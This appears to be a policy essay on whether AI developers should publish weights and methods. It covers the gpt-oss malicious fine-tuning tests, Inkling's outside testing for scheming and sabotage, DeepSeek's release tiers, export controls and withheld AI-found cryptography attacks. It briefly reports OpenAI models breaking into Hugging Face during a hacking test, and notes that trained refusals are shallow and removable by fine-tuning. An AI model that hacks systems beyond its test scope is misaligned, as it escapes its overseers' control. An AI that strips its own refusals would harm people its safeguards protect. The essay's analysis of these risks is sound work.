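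OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had rated below its "High" danger threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating known threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. It was generally slightly better than the open-weight models of the time. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it averaged about 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek's R1-0528 with a browser. It fell well short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

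The cybersecurity training, which used 264 practice puzzles from hacking competitions, achieved little. The model's improvement on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error. No model, including o3, completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching a private copy of a program for flaws, but so many attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

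OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities of open-weight models without substantially advancing them, and this contributed to its decision to publish. The comparison was cautious in one respect, because the researchers fine-tuned only their own model and so underestimated rival models. But their training data were limited and their tools simple, so a well-funded attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss than they did. The cybersecurity result is also out of date, because open-weight models have since become much better at hacking. A developer today would have to repeat the tests and could easily reach a different conclusion.

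### How Thinking Machines assessed Inkling

Thinking Machines, an American company led by Mira Murati, released the weights of its first model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026. Inkling has about a trillion weights and accepts text, images and sound, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines*. The company explained its decision two weeks later in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026).

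It began with its own tests, which had three parts:

- Dangerous knowledge in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether the model could apply it in realistic settings.
- A broad set of harmful requests, including some in which the model could use tools.
- Harmful prompts paired with innocent ones that looked similar, in 17 languages and in text, images and sound.

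Inkling and a smaller version, Inkling-Small, performed much like other open-weight models on all three. Four outside organisations also had early access. Scale AI looked for breaches of the company's rules, Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. The company then fine-tuned the models to find their worst-case abilities.

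It concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. Besides test scores, it considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, ease of customisation or accessibility might make a harmful ability easier to use. This addresses a limitation of the gpt-oss study, which compared models by their test scores but acknowledged that ease of fine-tuning might matter too.

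For more capable models, Thinking Machines proposes to widen access gradually. A small group would use the model over the internet first, then the public, with monitoring. Customers could also fine-tune the model while it stayed on the company's servers. The weights would come last, if at all. Every stage but the last is reversible, whereas each of OpenAI's stages for GPT-2 was a permanent release. The company also published its two models at different times. At Inkling's launch, Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the weights of Inkling-Small would follow after testing.

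Thinking Machines promises to choose the most open option that the evidence supports. This decision rule is the weak point in its approach, because the company hasn't yet said what evidence would justify moving to the next stage or make it stop. It also sells a fine-tuning service, so it benefits when customers want models they can alter. The outside testers make the assessment more credible, although the company itself summarised their findings.

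### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek published a more formal procedure, the 12-page *DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary*, on 3 December 2026. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* had given failing grades to DeepSeek, the American company xAI and the French company Mistral.

DeepSeek approves hosting a model and publishing its weights as separate decisions, so a model that is safe enough for its website may not be safe enough to download. It assesses the risks of cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. For each risk, it compares the model with the strongest open-weight model and with leading closed models available over the internet.

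| Tier | Position in a given risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below leading closed models | Analysis of how close the model is to a "red line"; safeguards, preferably ones that last after release; tests without filters; consideration of a staged release; approval by an ethics committee |
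| L3 | Level with or above leading closed models | As well as committee approval, a documented safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line |

Because DeepSeek grades each area separately, a model with mediocre overall scores can still reach L3. The flaw-finding model would be L3 for cyberattacks if it matched the best closed systems at hacking, even if it wrote poor essays. DeepSeek's rules would require its owner to show that the model was safely below the red line. Under Thinking Machines' approach, the owner would probably start by hosting it for selected defenders.

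According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026), DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, from management and from the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and can invite outside experts. DeepSeek also promises to keep its safety testers organisationally independent of the teams that manage releases, and to publish a summary of the test results and its reasons for the release with each model.

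DeepSeek's filter-free test is less demanding than OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning, because removing a filter leaves the trained refusals in place. But DeepSeek has committed itself to conditions for future models, whereas OpenAI and Thinking Machines mainly explained decisions about particular models. It is uncertain whether DeepSeek will keep to its conditions. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, Liu (刘, 2026) doubted that companies would strictly enforce voluntary commitments when safety conflicted with commercial interests. Most of the committee's members come from the company that wants to release the model.

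### If every developer used the same yardstick

DeepSeek's lowest tier is based on marginal risk. A single developer who reasons this way will rarely do much harm, but Tse and colleagues warned that if every developer does so, the baseline can rise with each release.

For example, suppose the best open-weight model scores 60 for hacking ability, the best closed model scores 80, and the red line is at 90. A model that scores 58 is L1, so its developer can publish it, and the best open score stays at 60. That score rises only when someone approves publishing a model in L2 or L3.

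Suppose five developers have unreleased models. One scores 70 and the others score 69, so all five are L2. Four ethics committees refuse to allow publication, but the strongest model's committee approves it. Once that model is published, the best open score is 70, so the other four models move into L1 and their developers can publish them without asking their committees again. The most permissive committee has in effect decided for all five companies. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg described how one optimist can override a cautious group, and in this case the optimist's decision also removes the others' reason for caution.

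The boundary between L2 and L3 moves as well. If the best closed score rises from 80 to 95, a model that scores 92 is only L2, although it is past the red line. Only the red-line analysis can then stop its release. DeepSeek requires that analysis for L2 models and says it will not release a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. According to Cheng (程, 2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, it also records each model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one, so it seems to have anticipated the difficulty. But an L1 model needs no red-line analysis, so if one developer publishes a model past the line, others can publish slightly weaker ones under the standard procedure.

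Testing errors also tend to raise the best open score. Some of the gpt-oss results had margins of error of several percentage points, which is enough to put a model in the wrong tier. If a developer wrongly grades a model as L1 and publishes it, that score rises, and a later error in the other direction can delay a release but cannot bring the score back down.

The rule would also slow some releases. Only the first company to surpass the best open model would have to do the extra tests and persuade its committee, so each company would have a reason to let another go first. Companies competing for attention and customers probably wouldn't wait long.

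For this reason, Wallace and colleagues advised developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk. To follow this advice, developers would need shared red lines that do not move when a rival releases a model. DeepSeek refers to categories of red line from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which other companies could also adopt. But ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and does not commit to publishing its full analyses of safety margins, so outsiders will find it hard to tell whether its red line has moved.

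### What people do with open weights

Attackers use open-weight models. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with either cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind. It also said good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

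This doesn't show how much of the harm would disappear without open weights. Some of the attackers were buying access to hosted models, and the ShinyHunters affiliates used Claude. Also, only hosted models leave records that a company can search for misuse, so a smaller share of misuse probably comes to light for open-weight models than for hosted ones.

The benefits of publishing weights are easier to see. Researchers can examine the inside of an open-weight model, which is how they discovered that trained refusals are shallow, according to Thinking Machines. Defenders can also adapt the models. The winners of a competition run by DARPA, the American military research agency, fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws, and OpenAI turned gpt-oss into models that check content against safety rules.

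Open weights can also protect privacy, since a hospital or ministry can run the model without sending its records to anyone. The customers whose requests Moonshot allegedly passed to Claude would have avoided that risk by running Kimi's weights on their own machines. Open weights also put downward pressure on prices. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

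Publishing a model's weights gives users independence, because neither the supplier nor a government can suddenly take the model away from someone who already has them. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, explains that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it turned the models off for all its customers worldwide. Businesses that had built products on Fable 5 lost it without warning because of a dispute they had no part in.

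### The American dispute over Chinese models

Kimi K3 alarmed some American officials. In July 2026 the Trump administration considered measures including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of distilling American models, and some officials reportedly wanted to ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

The case for restrictions rests mainly on national security. *Red Lines* (2026), an American report from June, called advanced Chinese AI a serious and growing threat. It counted at least seven Chinese developers that release formidable systems with open weights. If those systems gained some of their ability by distilling American models, as has been alleged, American companies that use them are rewarding the taking of American work. Every business that builds on a Chinese model also adds to China's influence over how the technology develops.

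The industry responded on 24 July with a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It compared open weights to open-source software, which supports most of the internet and is used by the American military. The letter had 77 signatories within three days (PPC Land, *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*, 2026) and 235 by August, including Nvidia, Amazon and OpenAI (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). The signatories argued that closed models are not inherently safe, because they can suffer breaches, misuse and failures that outsiders cannot detect.

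Many of the signatories had a commercial interest in the outcome. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, and companies that build on cheap models would pay more without them. Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) asked whether the signatories' support was genuine. One signatory, the software company Replit, worried about the precedent a ban would set.

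Anthropic did not sign, and some people accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a statement on 27 July that it had never advocated one. The statement (Anthropic, 2026) called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and argued that banning American businesses from using them would miss the people who cause harm, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. It argued that such a ban would also fail to address Amodei's greatest fear, that an authoritarian state might use AI to gain permanent military superiority, because that state could train its most dangerous model in secret and never publish it.

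Anthropic asked for three other measures: tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. It also disputed the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers, citing pandemic viruses as a likely exception. The tests would have to be global to work, so China would have to agree to them. Amodei thought it might do so for biological weapons, because it would benefit too.

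In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, the London law firm Mishcon de Reya was unconvinced and found the complaint about distillation awkward from an industry that had faced lawsuits for training on allegedly pirated books. It also noted that Anthropic sells to the American government, so Anthropic's objection to powerful AI in state hands applies only to some states. The firm argued that this might be sound policy, but "it is not a safety argument". It cited a July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a website that distributes AI models, during an internal test of hacking ability. Keeping the weights of OpenAI's models private had not prevented the damage.

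Anthropic's argument against the ban is strong on misuse, because a criminal abroad can download Kimi K3 whatever American law requires of American businesses. A ban would do more to limit dependence on Chinese suppliers, but its scope would be hard to define. Thinking Machines used data from Kimi K2.5 in the last phase of Inkling's training, so officials would have to decide whether an American model trained partly on data from a Chinese one counts as Chinese. Compulsory testing addresses misuse more directly, though only in countries that require it.

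### China's unsettled position

The Chinese government could do far more than an American ban because it can stop Chinese companies from publishing weights. It has not done so yet, and in a speech on 17 July 2026 Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Some observers took this as a commitment to open weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, disagrees because Xi also called for security and controllability and for better measures against loss of control. Webster thinks Beijing wants both openness and security and has not decided how to balance them.

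Open weights benefit China by spreading its technology around the world, attracting investors and talent to its start-ups, and undercutting American companies' prices. They also suit China because it is short of advanced chips, and foreign users run the models on their own hardware. A Chinese law professor quoted in the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* expects countries that adopt the models to also accept Chinese technical standards.

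Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead Beijing to restrict releases. Internet use in China already involves identity checks and surveillance, and the models are trained to observe some political limits. He thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests is a more plausible reason for restrictions. In July, American and British government testers still rated leading Chinese models well behind the best at hacking, but open-weight models have been catching up quickly, so that gap may not last.

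There are signs that China's policy is becoming more selective. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, is partly a response to the spread of open-source models, although it is not binding. Meinhardt and Nong (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, found that state support had contributed substantially to the success of Chinese open-weight models but saw no guarantee that it would continue. DeepSeek's tiers would fit a system in which ordinary models stay open and the most dangerous ones do not. If China made similar tiers compulsory, that would probably reduce the supply of dangerous open-weight models more than anything the United States could do alone.

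### Where export controls still work

Export controls work by restricting suppliers. Once a model's weights are on public websites, foreign users can download them without a supplier, so the government has no one to restrict. American export law generally does not apply to technology and software that the owner has made freely available to the public.

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the first American export controls on model weights. The rule exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, on the reasoning that there was little point in restricting them when anyone could download something stronger. Each stronger open-weight release would therefore have loosened the rule for closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule before it took effect.

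Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right points in the supply chain. The most obvious point is before publication, while one company still holds the only copies. The June order to Anthropic shows that the government can also act against a hosted model, though with serious harm to legitimate customers. It is debatable, however, whether letting a foreigner use a model over the internet counts as exporting it. Sanctions on a foreign developer could cut it off from American customers, suppliers and investors. They would not delete the models it had already published, but they might make it more cautious about publishing another.

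Chips are another point of control, because few companies can make the best ones. Running the most capable open-weight models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware, according to Webster, and training their successors takes much more. But an attacker who needs a model for only a few hours can rent the computing power cheaply. Chip controls are therefore better at slowing development of the next open-weight model than at preventing misuse of the current one.

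## Deciding whether to publish algorithms, papers and code

A company that keeps its weights private still has to decide what its researchers may reveal about how they made the model. The team behind the flaw-finding model might want to publish a paper on the training method, the training code, or only a list of the flaws the model found. Publishing the method would let a well-funded group train its own version, but a method is much harder to keep secret than weights.

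### Why ideas escape

Inkling's trillion weights take up about two terabytes at two bytes each. A security team can limit who copies a file that large and watch for anyone sending it out of the building. But the idea behind a training method may fit in a paragraph, and everyone who worked on it takes it to their next job. An employer can sue over stolen trade secrets, but courts struggle to separate a secret from ordinary professional skill. California, home to many AI companies, also does not enforce most agreements not to join a competitor.

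Other people can also discover the same idea independently. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised a way for strangers to exchange coded messages without first sharing a key. GCHQ kept it secret until 1997, but three researchers at MIT published essentially the same system in 1977, so GCHQ's lead lasted about four years.

Code is easier to withhold than an idea because it is longer and nobody memorises it. But Shevlane and Dafoe pointed out that withholding code mostly hinders less capable groups. AI coding tools now lower that barrier too, because they can write much of the missing software from a description.

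### The choices

| Choice | What outsiders get | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Publish in full | The method and evidence, often with code | Attackers get everything that defenders get |
| Publish the result without the method | Knowledge that something is possible, perhaps with proof | The announcement attracts people who work out the method |
| Delay | Nothing at first, the full paper later | Someone else publishes first, or defenders waste the time |
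| Share with a closed group | The method, for selected people only | A member leaks it, or the group excludes people who could have helped |
| Stay silent | Nothing | Defenders don't know that they need to prepare |

A developer can combine these options, and the best combination depends on what defenders need to know. To repair a program, its maker needs the details of the flaw but not the training method of the model that found it. The flaw-finding company can therefore report each flaw privately, publish it after the repair, and keep the method secret with little harm to defence. A weakness in encryption is harder to handle because, although website owners only need to know which system to replace, the cryptographers who design the replacement need to understand the attack.

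### Google's attempt to prove a result without revealing it

In March 2026 researchers at Google and their collaborators tried the second choice in the table for their work on attacking elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects web traffic, private messages and Bitcoin. This cryptography relies on a mathematical problem that ordinary computers are thought unable to solve in any useful time, but that a large quantum computer could solve. No such machine exists yet. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) estimated that an attack would need fewer than half a million physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. Earlier estimates were nearly 20 times higher.

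The group had published such methods in full before. This time it reasoned that the software industry's usual embargo of a few months suits flaws that a vendor can patch, whereas replacing cryptography takes years. But defenders still needed the estimate, because people who think an attack is further off than it is will put off preparing for it. So the group published a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces readers that someone possesses a thing without showing it to them. It worked as follows:

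1. The researchers published a hash of their secret circuit, the sequence of operations for the most expensive step of the attack. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the original.
2. They used the circuit itself to generate nine thousand test inputs, so that they could not simply pick inputs on which it happened to work.
3. A program ran the circuit on those inputs and checked both its answers and its size.
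4. They published a cryptographic proof that the program had run correctly and the circuit had passed.

The secret did not last long, as Craig Gidney, who had found the improvement, recounts in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026). About two months after publication, André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, described circuits that needed similar resources overall and slightly fewer of the most resource-intensive operations. He had read the group's earlier papers, one of which explained a space-saving way to multiply that the secret circuit also used. In October, *Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound* (Ivezic, 2026) examined a circuit that needed 893 logical (error-corrected) qubits for the same step, compared with 1,175 for Google's.

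The proof itself also had a fault. Bischoff reports in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that a team led by Keegan Ryan showed the published software would accept false claims, including that an attack could work without any of the operations on which it depends. Google's researchers corrected the software in April, but readers who cannot see a method depend entirely on the tool used to verify it.

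Gidney gives three reasons to expect such secrets to fail: an announcement draws attention to the problem, makes a solution easier to find by revealing that one exists, and shows criminals and spies whom to threaten. The added attention alone can make a secret much shorter-lived. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two groups are working on a problem and each has a 5% chance of solving it in any month. The chance that at least one succeeds in a given month is 1 − 0.95², or about 10%, so the secret lasts ten months on average. If the announcement raises the number of groups to 20, the monthly chance rises to 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, and the secret lasts less than two months on average.

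Gidney now thinks that researchers "should just publish openly". His experience is good evidence about a small field whose members had already published most of the ingredients. It is weaker evidence about a method that depends on an unreleased AI model and a lot of computing power, because far fewer of the people an announcement attracts could reproduce the method.

### Independent discovery in autumn 2026

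AI has made simultaneous discovery more common. In the logic puzzle 3-SAT, a solver must set n true-or-false variables so that every condition on a list holds. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that, for some fixed c greater than zero, any method needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a refutation of this conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), on 26 October 2026. According to *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026), the core discovery dated from 16 October, and Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only on puzzles with more than 10^10000 variables.

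*The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, describes how researchers posted simpler proofs within days. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) discusses another simplification, which followed a month later. On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a 1970s conjecture about which formulas a computer can evaluate with a reasonable number of additions and multiplications. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, reported both releases in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

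If one leading laboratory can solve a hard, well-known problem with its newest model, another probably can too. A laboratory that withholds such a result should therefore expect a lead of weeks or months over its closest rival. However, the evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because it comes from famous problems that everyone in the field wanted to solve. A weakness that nobody else is looking for might stay hidden much longer. Announcement dates are also a poor guide to discovery dates, because a company that expects a rival to publish has a strong reason to release its own result at once. Outsiders also cannot count the results that a laboratory found but never announced.

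The simpler proofs show how quickly a published method becomes easier to understand, which matters if the method is dangerous. The people who wrote them had already seen that the hypothesis was false and how one refutation worked, so the proofs do not show that outsiders would soon have found a refutation unaided.

Withholding a discovery gains the least time when the tool that made it is on public sale. Hall's *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* describes an MIT doctoral student and two University of California cryptographers who used the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, in different ways and proved the same result. Before holding back a paper, a developer can ask a publicly available model to solve the same problem. If it succeeds, anyone with an account may be able to do the same, and secrecy will achieve little. If only an unreleased model can solve it,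 the secret may last until someone releases a comparable model.

### The cryptography findings of November and December 2026

Anthropic published some findings about cryptography in late November 2026, and both Anthropic and OpenAI withheld others. The published findings concerned lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers have built new encryption systems on lattice problems because they expect these problems to be hard for quantum computers to solve, and the American standards agency NIST has adopted two such systems, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. An unreleased Claude model found a faster quantum method for some of these problems. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, meaning it grows roughly like n raised to a power of log n. This is slower than ideal for practical use but far faster than exponential time.

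According to Shao (2026), in *Days after Anthropic's cryptography breakthrough*, Anthropic first shared the results privately, sending them on 16 November to several researchers who later joined the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 specialists. Two weeks later, Anthropic published four papers, three of which support the security of some lattice systems. The panel concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break either standard. One member, Noah Stephens-Davidowitz, told Shao that running the attack would take a computer much larger than the observable universe. The panel still expected the attack to improve and advised organisations to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers.

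Confidentiality was hard to maintain even for two weeks. Charles Hoskinson, one of the people Anthropic had briefed, posted a hash of the main paper's title so that he could later prove he had known it. A hash can't be reversed, but anyone can check a guessed title by hashing it and comparing the results. Michael DeBono did this with the help of two AI models and found the title. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, asked why Anthropic had not released the paper once rumours began, given that it posed no imminent threat. One reason may be that the two weeks gave specialists time to check the result and prepare a sober assessment. But only the paper could settle the rumours, which frightened people in the meantime.

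The unpublished findings concern cryptography already in use. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects American government communications and spies on foreign ones, said AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting current encryption. It told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. In a joint statement with two other government bodies the same day, it said there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

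Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, had always existed, and were unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and have not said whether they found the same weaknesses.

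Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning supports publishing the lattice method but withholding a practical attack on current encryption. Attackers cannot use the lattice method, and cryptographers need to study it, so publishing it carries little risk and helps defence. Attackers could use a practical attack immediately, while defenders would need months or years to replace vulnerable systems. Defenders can start that work without knowing how the attack works, but officials are asking organisations to do expensive work based on a warning that only a small group can check. A zero-knowledge proof might help others check it, though Google's experience suggests that it could also attract more people to the problem.

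Keeping the method secret also cannot protect everything. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later, and switching to new encryption does not protect messages they have already copied. If the weaknesses have always existed, a foreign agency may have found them years ago, in which case secrecy protects nobody from that agency.

Within days, the debate shifted from whether to publish results to whether to do the research at all. *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relayed reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had paused their work on breaking encryption after the Trump administration asked them to. Intelligence officials reportedly feared that China might steal the research. *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026) cited a Reuters report that the NSA was considering security clearances for sensitive research and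 privileged access to discoveries. The NSA denied wanting to slow technological progress and said it was helping the companies resist espionage.

Cryptographers objected strongly. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that attempts to break encryption make it stronger, because people trust a system that has survived them. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) warns that limiting researchers' ability to find vulnerabilities could leave American consumers, businesses and the government more exposed. Grubbs, an academic cryptographer, expects large companies to negotiate exceptions while start-ups and universities lose access to the best tools. Anthropic already forbids customers to use Claude to develop new ways of breaking widely used cryptography, and admits that its filters may block some legitimate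 mathematics.

A pause has one advantage over secrecy, since a method that hasn't been found can't be stolen. But it would stop the work that tests the replacements, such as the three lattice papers that support their security. Giving the NSA privileged access would reveal the weaknesses to an agency that has reasons to exploit them as well as to fix them. Withholding a specific attack while defenders migrate is much easier to justify than stopping the search for attacks altogether.

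### Telling caution from commercial secrecy

Developers also withhold methods because rivals would copy them. In November 2026 the evaluator METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which drew on Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could accelerate other developers.

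That reason is consistent with either a safety motive or a competitive one. If faster progress across the industry is dangerous, keeping research shortcuts from rivals makes everyone safer. It also preserves Anthropic's lead, so a company that cared only about its lead would have redacted the same passages.

Google DeepMind's reasons for delaying papers look more commercial. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the laboratory had tightened its internal review and introduced a six-month embargo on some "strategic" papers about generative AI. People told the newspaper that the laboratory had become reluctant to publish work that competitors could exploit or that made Google's Gemini model look bad. An embargo on a method might limit misuse as a side effect, but withholding an unflattering comparison protects only the company's reputation and deprives users of information that could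 help them choose a safer product.

Outsiders can't observe a company's motives, but they can look at what it gives up. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward the replacement of their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027, a costly step that would be strange if they did not believe their own warning. A company that keeps a profitable method secret while selling the model it produced gives up nothing, so its secrecy is poor evidence of caution. Another clue is who could use the missing detail. A trick that makes a billion-dollar training run 10% cheaper would greatly benefit a rival laboratory but be of little use to criminals.

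Outside reviewers provide a better check. METR saw the evidence that Anthropic removed and told the public that the redactions covered most of what it had found informative. Readers would not otherwise have known how much was missing. A developer could also give the reason for each redaction, name the event that would end it, such as a repair or a rival's publication, and let the evaluator say whether it agrees. These terms, especially the last, would be uncomfortable for a company that only wanted to protect its business.

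### What researchers thought in 2019

Scientists who normally publish everything may resist any of these restrictions. The best available survey of their opinions dates from 2019, during OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 and three years before ChatGPT. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues contacted 3,030 researchers who had presented papers at two leading machine-learning conferences. Between 16 September and 13 October 2019, 524 of them (17%) completed at least part of the survey.

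Fifty-nine percent of respondents agreed that research institutions should practise pre-publication review (20% strongly, 39% somewhat). The questionnaire defined such review as serious, informed discussion of the ethical implications of publishing, so respondents could support it without thinking that anyone should ever withhold a paper.

The researchers also said how openly they thought different parts of research should be shared, with each respondent seeing three items from a list of seven. While 84% said that researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, only 22% said the same of the trained model. Fewer respondents supported compulsory sharing of code and training data than of results and detailed methods, though most still wanted to encourage sharing.

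These priorities would suit a developer worried about weak attackers better than one worried about strong rivals. Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in universities, although Zhang and colleagues found no significant differences between academic and industry researchers' views on sharing. Opinions may well have changed since 2019, because few researchers then had to consider a model that could find weaknesses in widely used encryption.

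### When physicists and cryptographers held back

Scientists have tried withholding research before, with mixed results. In early 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard began asking colleagues to keep quiet about uranium fission because he feared that Germany would build a bomb. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris declined, and in April it published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases, which suggested that a chain reaction was possible. Once one group had refused, silence seemed pointless to the others, and researchers in New York published too.

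A more organised system worked better. In 1940 the American physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journal editors to send sensitive papers to a committee before printing them, and authors voluntarily agreed to wait. The journals recorded when papers arrived and printed a number of them after the war, so the authors did not lose credit for their discoveries. This removed one of the main reasons for a scientist to publish without waiting. AI developers could protect credit in the same way by depositing a dated hash of a finding.

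The results that stayed secret included Enrico Fermi's measurements showing that very pure graphite could help sustain a chain reaction. German physicists tested less pure graphite, judged it unsuitable and relied on scarce heavy water instead. Historians disagree about how much this delayed the German programme. In 1942, however, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American papers on fission had disappeared from the journals, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a programme.

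Cryptographers faced a similar request in peacetime. As academic work on encryption grew in the late 1970s, the NSA worried that it would help foreign governments protect their messages. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended a voluntary review in which authors would send manuscripts to the NSA, which could ask for changes, and would be free to refuse. George Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Three years earlier the government had briefly imposed a secrecy order on an encryption device he had tried to patent.

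Some authors took part, but many did not, and the field continued to publish. In 1989 Xerox held back a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle after the NSA objected. Someone passed a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet. The physicists had belonged to a small community, feared the same enemy, and needed expensive laboratories to repeat one another's work. The cryptographers needed only pencils and computers, and many saw the government as part of the threat. AI research has features of both cases. Its most advanced experiments need expensive equipment that a few companies own, but its researchers live in rival countries and disagree about whom to fear.

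### What American law allows

The First Amendment to the US Constitution makes it hard for the government to compel secrecy. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, an order that forbids publication in advance. In 1979 a federal judge did bar the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, but the government abandoned the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar information.

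Courts have extended some of this protection to software. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged rules that required a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court held that source code is protected expression and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint. The court then withdrew the decision so it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

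First Amendment protection for code is limited because code also makes machines do things, and courts give the government more freedom to regulate what code does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court upheld an order that stopped a website from posting a program for unlocking DVDs. A paper explaining how to train a flaw-finding model would therefore have stronger protection than a program that attacks computers. Weights are harder to classify because they control a machine, as code does, but programmers can't read them.

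American export rules can also make withholding a technology as a precaution more burdensome than publishing it. They exempt most published technology, as well as fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists intend to publish and on which they have accepted no secrecy restrictions. But researchers who keep a controlled technology within a closed group may need a licence before showing it to a foreign member, even one who works in the same building in the United States.

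In The National Interest in 2024, De Luca-Baratta and Curtis proposed barring federally funded researchers from sharing code with potential combat uses unless they had a waiver. They mainly wanted to restrict algorithms that coordinate swarms, learn from several kinds of media and exercise analytical judgement, because such systems could automate an attack from beginning to end. They modelled the restrictions on the rules for biological research that could cause harm, but wanted stricter enforcement because code is easy to pass on.

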